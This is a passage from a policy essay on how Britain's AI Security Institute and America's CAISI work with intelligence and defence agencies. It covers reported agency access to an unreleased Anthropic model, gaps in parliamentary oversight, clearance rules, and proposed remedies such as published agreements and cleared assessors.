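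Published research is an imperfect measure of AISI's work, because work with security partners is the most likely to stay secret. AISI could be spending much more of its time on weapons and hacking than a reader would guess from its publications.

### Did the security partners narrow the agenda?

In the American case, politicians seem to have done more than security agencies to narrow the research. When the institute formed the TRAINS Taskforce with its security partners, it could still examine risks to privacy and civil rights. Seven months later, Lutnick narrowed the subjects the institute could study.

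Before the American institute became CAISI, its joint tests with AISI already focused on biology, hacking, software and safeguards. CAISI still studied AI's effects on political speech, but only where those effects were part of the contest with China.

An institute can work with a signals intelligence agency and still study harms to consumers, workers and privacy, as Australia's government asked its institute to do.

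Security partners may still influence the agenda in less visible ways. If the NCSC urgently needs a test of a new model, AISI can postpone a study of emotional reliance on chatbots without announcing a change of policy. Senior appointments may have a similar effect. AISI's interim director in mid-2026 came from GCHQ and presumably knew more about that agency's concerns than about employment discrimination. AISI does not appear to publish how it divides its staff between subjects, so outsiders can't measure either effect.

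### When a tester also wants to use the model

In April 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop*, although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. One of the sources said the model was also being used more widely within the Pentagon, which was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. The NSA's British counterparts had said they had access to Mythos through AISI.

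Axios did not report what GCHQ's "access" to the model involved. Staff might have helped AISI test the model on a simulated network, which is the partnership's purpose. They might have searched British government systems for flaws, as departments later did openly with other models, or looked for ways into foreign networks. Axios had little more information about the NSA's use of the model. Most other organisations with the model were searching their own systems for weaknesses.

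#### Did Anthropic agree?

Anthropic probably agreed to the NSA's access in some form. It had limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations and named only 12, and one of Axios's sources said the NSA was among the unnamed ones. Anthropic's known objections to military use were also fairly narrow. In its dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes", it refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons, neither of which includes spying on a foreign government's computers.

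The British case is less clear because the agencies got the model through a testing institute. Anthropic knew that AISI worked with the NCSC, and may have approved of the agencies' access. But it could have agreed to testing without agreeing to an intelligence operation. Neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have published the terms on which AISI received the model.

NIST's outline of CAISI's agreements shows that the developers expected security agencies to take part in testing. It doesn't show whether an agency may keep a model after testing, use it in operations, or pass what it finds to colleagues who break into foreign networks. Only the full agreements could settle that, and NIST does not appear to have published them.

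#### Did the public agree?

The public had no direct say, and Parliament had little information. Westminster Brief records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had used its early access to Mythos and Fable to identify risks in advance. The minister described testing but did not mention the intelligence agencies. Voters accept that spies keep their methods secret, and a government need not announce each tool that GCHQ uses. However, AISI's founding paper promised "publicly accountable evaluations", and quietly supplying models to spies does not fit that description.

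The two purposes also call for different technical arrangements. A developer that lets testers use a model on its own servers can see their queries and end their access. An intelligence agency would not want a company to see its questions about a foreign target, so it would prefer a copy on its own machines, where the developer can't check how the agency uses the model. If developers come to suspect that test copies will be used for spying, they may stop lending AISI models with the safeguards removed.

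### Who can look at the joint work?

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) can see secret material. Its website lists the bodies it oversees, which include GCHQ, MI5, MI6, Defence Intelligence and the Home Office's Homeland Security Group, but not AISI or Dstl. The ISC can examine the NCSC's side of joint work through its oversight of GCHQ.

| Joint work | Who in the legislature can see secrets | Likely gap |
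|---|---|---|
| AISI and the NCSC | The ISC, through its oversight of GCHQ | AISI's own decisions and files |
| AISI and the Home Office | The ISC, for work involving Homeland Security Group | Work with the police or the rest of the ministry |
| AISI and Dstl | No committee with a clear right | Most classified tests on weapons |
| CAISI and the NSA | The House and Senate intelligence committees | CAISI's side, which other committees oversee |

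The gap in oversight is most serious for the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), because the government has published least about it. The Commons Defence Committee can question the Ministry of Defence, but ministers largely decide which secret information the committee sees.

Ordinary committees can ask AISI and the NCSC about their open work. The chair of the Treasury Committee wrote to the NCSC about frontier models in June 2026, and the committee published the letter that September (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director that his committee's request for AISI to attend a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when members of Parliament would be away for their party conferences.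 It gave evidence on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

The ISC has also had problems. The prime minister nominates its members, with some consultation of the opposition leader, according to the Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee*. In 2025 the committee's chair, Lord Beamish, called it "the only body which can scrutinise" the intelligence agencies' work. Yet the previous committee ended in May 2024 and Parliament did not appoint a new one until December, so nobody did this work for about seven months.

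The Record's *British intelligence facing 'oversight crisis' from government interference* reports that Beamish also warned of an "oversight crisis", which he attributed to the Cabinet Office's control of the Intelligence and Security Committee's (ISC) staff and money. AISI has since moved into the Cabinet Office. If the ISC began overseeing AISI's secret work and nothing else changed, it would depend for its staff on the department it was examining. In its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), the committee welcomed "first signs of action" on its governance, resources and remit.

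In the United States, members of Congress outside the intelligence committees have less access to classified information. Budd and Khanna asked about the pause on CAISI's reports, and neither appears to have received a public answer. Even the intelligence committees would find it hard to follow a joint NSA and CAISI test from start to finish, because they oversee the NSA, while CAISI answers mainly to the committees that oversee commerce and science.

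Auditors can fill only some of the gaps. Britain's National Audit Office examines the accounts of government departments and intelligence agencies, so it could find that AISI had paid for a secure laboratory it hardly used. It would be less able to judge whether Dstl had written good questions about nerve agents. The Information Commissioner can examine some withheld documents if someone complains, but the complainant first has to know roughly what to ask for.

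### Clearance, nationality and recruitment

AISI has recruited well despite these complications. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing leading technical specialists into government on lower pay than companies offer. Its flexible rules on clearance and nationality probably help. In job advertisements, it has asked everyone for basic checks, preferred candidates who could pass a counter-terrorism check, and required higher clearance only for some posts. It has also encouraged people to apply even if they don't meet the civil service's usual nationality rules.

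Those rules do not help a foreign researcher who wants to work on secret tests. Britain normally expects several years of residence before it grants higher clearances, because officials need a history they can check. A researcher newly arrived from Toronto or Paris could work at AISI on persuasion or loss of control, but might wait years to join the most sensitive work with Dstl. This may be a bigger problem in AI than in other fields, because many of its best researchers have moved between countries to study or work.

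Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to publish how many candidates it loses this way. The problem is probably larger in the United States because security clearances there require citizenship.

Foreign collaboration has survived in open research. AISI has housed the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio leads, and it tested Kimi K3 with CAISI. In secret work, Five Eyes partners such as Canada have an advantage over Japan, regardless of their researchers' abilities.

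The reorganisation that brought AISI into the Cabinet Office also put security vetting under a new agency in what the Cabinet Office calls its "family" of organisations. This might help AISI get urgent cases processed, but there is no published evidence yet that checks have become faster.

### Possible remedies

#### Separate open and classified teams

An institute could keep one team for secret work and another that hires from any country and publishes by default. Giving the open team its own budget would stop urgent NCSC requests from using up the money for research on social effects. Separate teams would also make it clearer to developers which staff might share a model with intelligence agencies.

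Having separate open and classified teams would duplicate some work, and the tests would be worse if the teams talked too little. The open team might spend months on a question that the classified team already knew to be unimportant. AISI is too small to employ two complete sets of specialists. A few people with clearance would have to work across both teams and warn the open one about wasted effort without revealing why.

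#### Independent assessors with clearance

Liu's proposal to use assessors from federally funded research centres addresses the objection that the NSA both sets and applies its own standard. In the paper, published by the Federation of American Scientists, she accepts that another layer of review takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres are already equipped for the work. Time could still be short, because a ten-day review would use a third of the 30 days the government gets with a covered model.

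Britain could oversee this work in much the same way as it oversees surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has inspectors who check how the intelligence agencies use their powers to intercept messages. A similar office could inspect the classified tests that AISI runs with Dstl and check whether agencies used the test models for anything other than testing. It could also examine how the Home Office uses AISI's crime research, which might otherwise be used for surveillance. The main difficulty would be finding inspectors who understand both AI and weapons but have never worked for the bodies they inspect.

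Burnham has made independent verification one of his four principles for AI, according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He was talking about experts checking developers, possibly from inside their laboratories. He did not propose similar checks on AISI, although outsiders also have to take its classified tests on trust.

An easier first step would be to add AISI's secret work to the ISC's remit. An Act of Parliament and a memorandum of understanding define that remit, so the government and the committee could probably make this change by amending the memorandum. The committee would also need technical advisers, and staff whom the Cabinet Office does not control.

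#### Published agreements

AISI and CAISI could publish the main terms of their agreements with developers and security partners, especially who may use a test model, for what purpose, and when they must delete it. A ban on operational use without the developer's separate consent would resolve most of the questions about Mythos. Publishing the terms would also let members of Parliament ask whether an agency had kept to them.

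The institutes could publish these terms without revealing a test question or a company's technical secrets. But an intelligence agency that disliked the terms might go straight to the developer, as the NSA apparently did with Mythos, and the institute would then have less influence. To prevent this, the government would need to apply the same terms to every agency that receives an unreleased model.

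#### Deadlines for declassification

Normal deadlines for releasing government records are far too slow for AI. The United States automatically declassifies many records after 25 years, and British departments usually transfer historical records to the National Archives after 20. The results of cyber tests lose their sensitivity much sooner. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every five months, it grows about 28-fold in two years, so an old score is of very little use for judging what current models can do.

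AISI and its partners could agree to review each secret result after a year or two and publish whatever no longer needs protection. They should not promise to release everything by then, because the knowledge needed to make a nerve agent does not go out of date. Reviews would take time from the cleared experts who run new tests. Partners might also share less if they feared that a reviewer would overrule them, so they would need a right to object, but should have to explain their objections to an assessor.

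#### An institute outside the ministries

The British government once planned to make AISI an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but do not run day to day. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that a planned AI bill would do this and make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. By November 2026 Britain had no such law, and AISI had moved closer to the prime minister.

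If AISI were independent of ministers, they would find it harder to drop a subject such as bias with a press release, or to stop the institute from publishing an awkward result. AISI might get slower access to secret material and to the prime minister, however. Parliament would also have to write subjects such as bias into the law, because an independent institute with a remit limited to weapons, hacking and crime would have no more reason to study bias than AISI has now.
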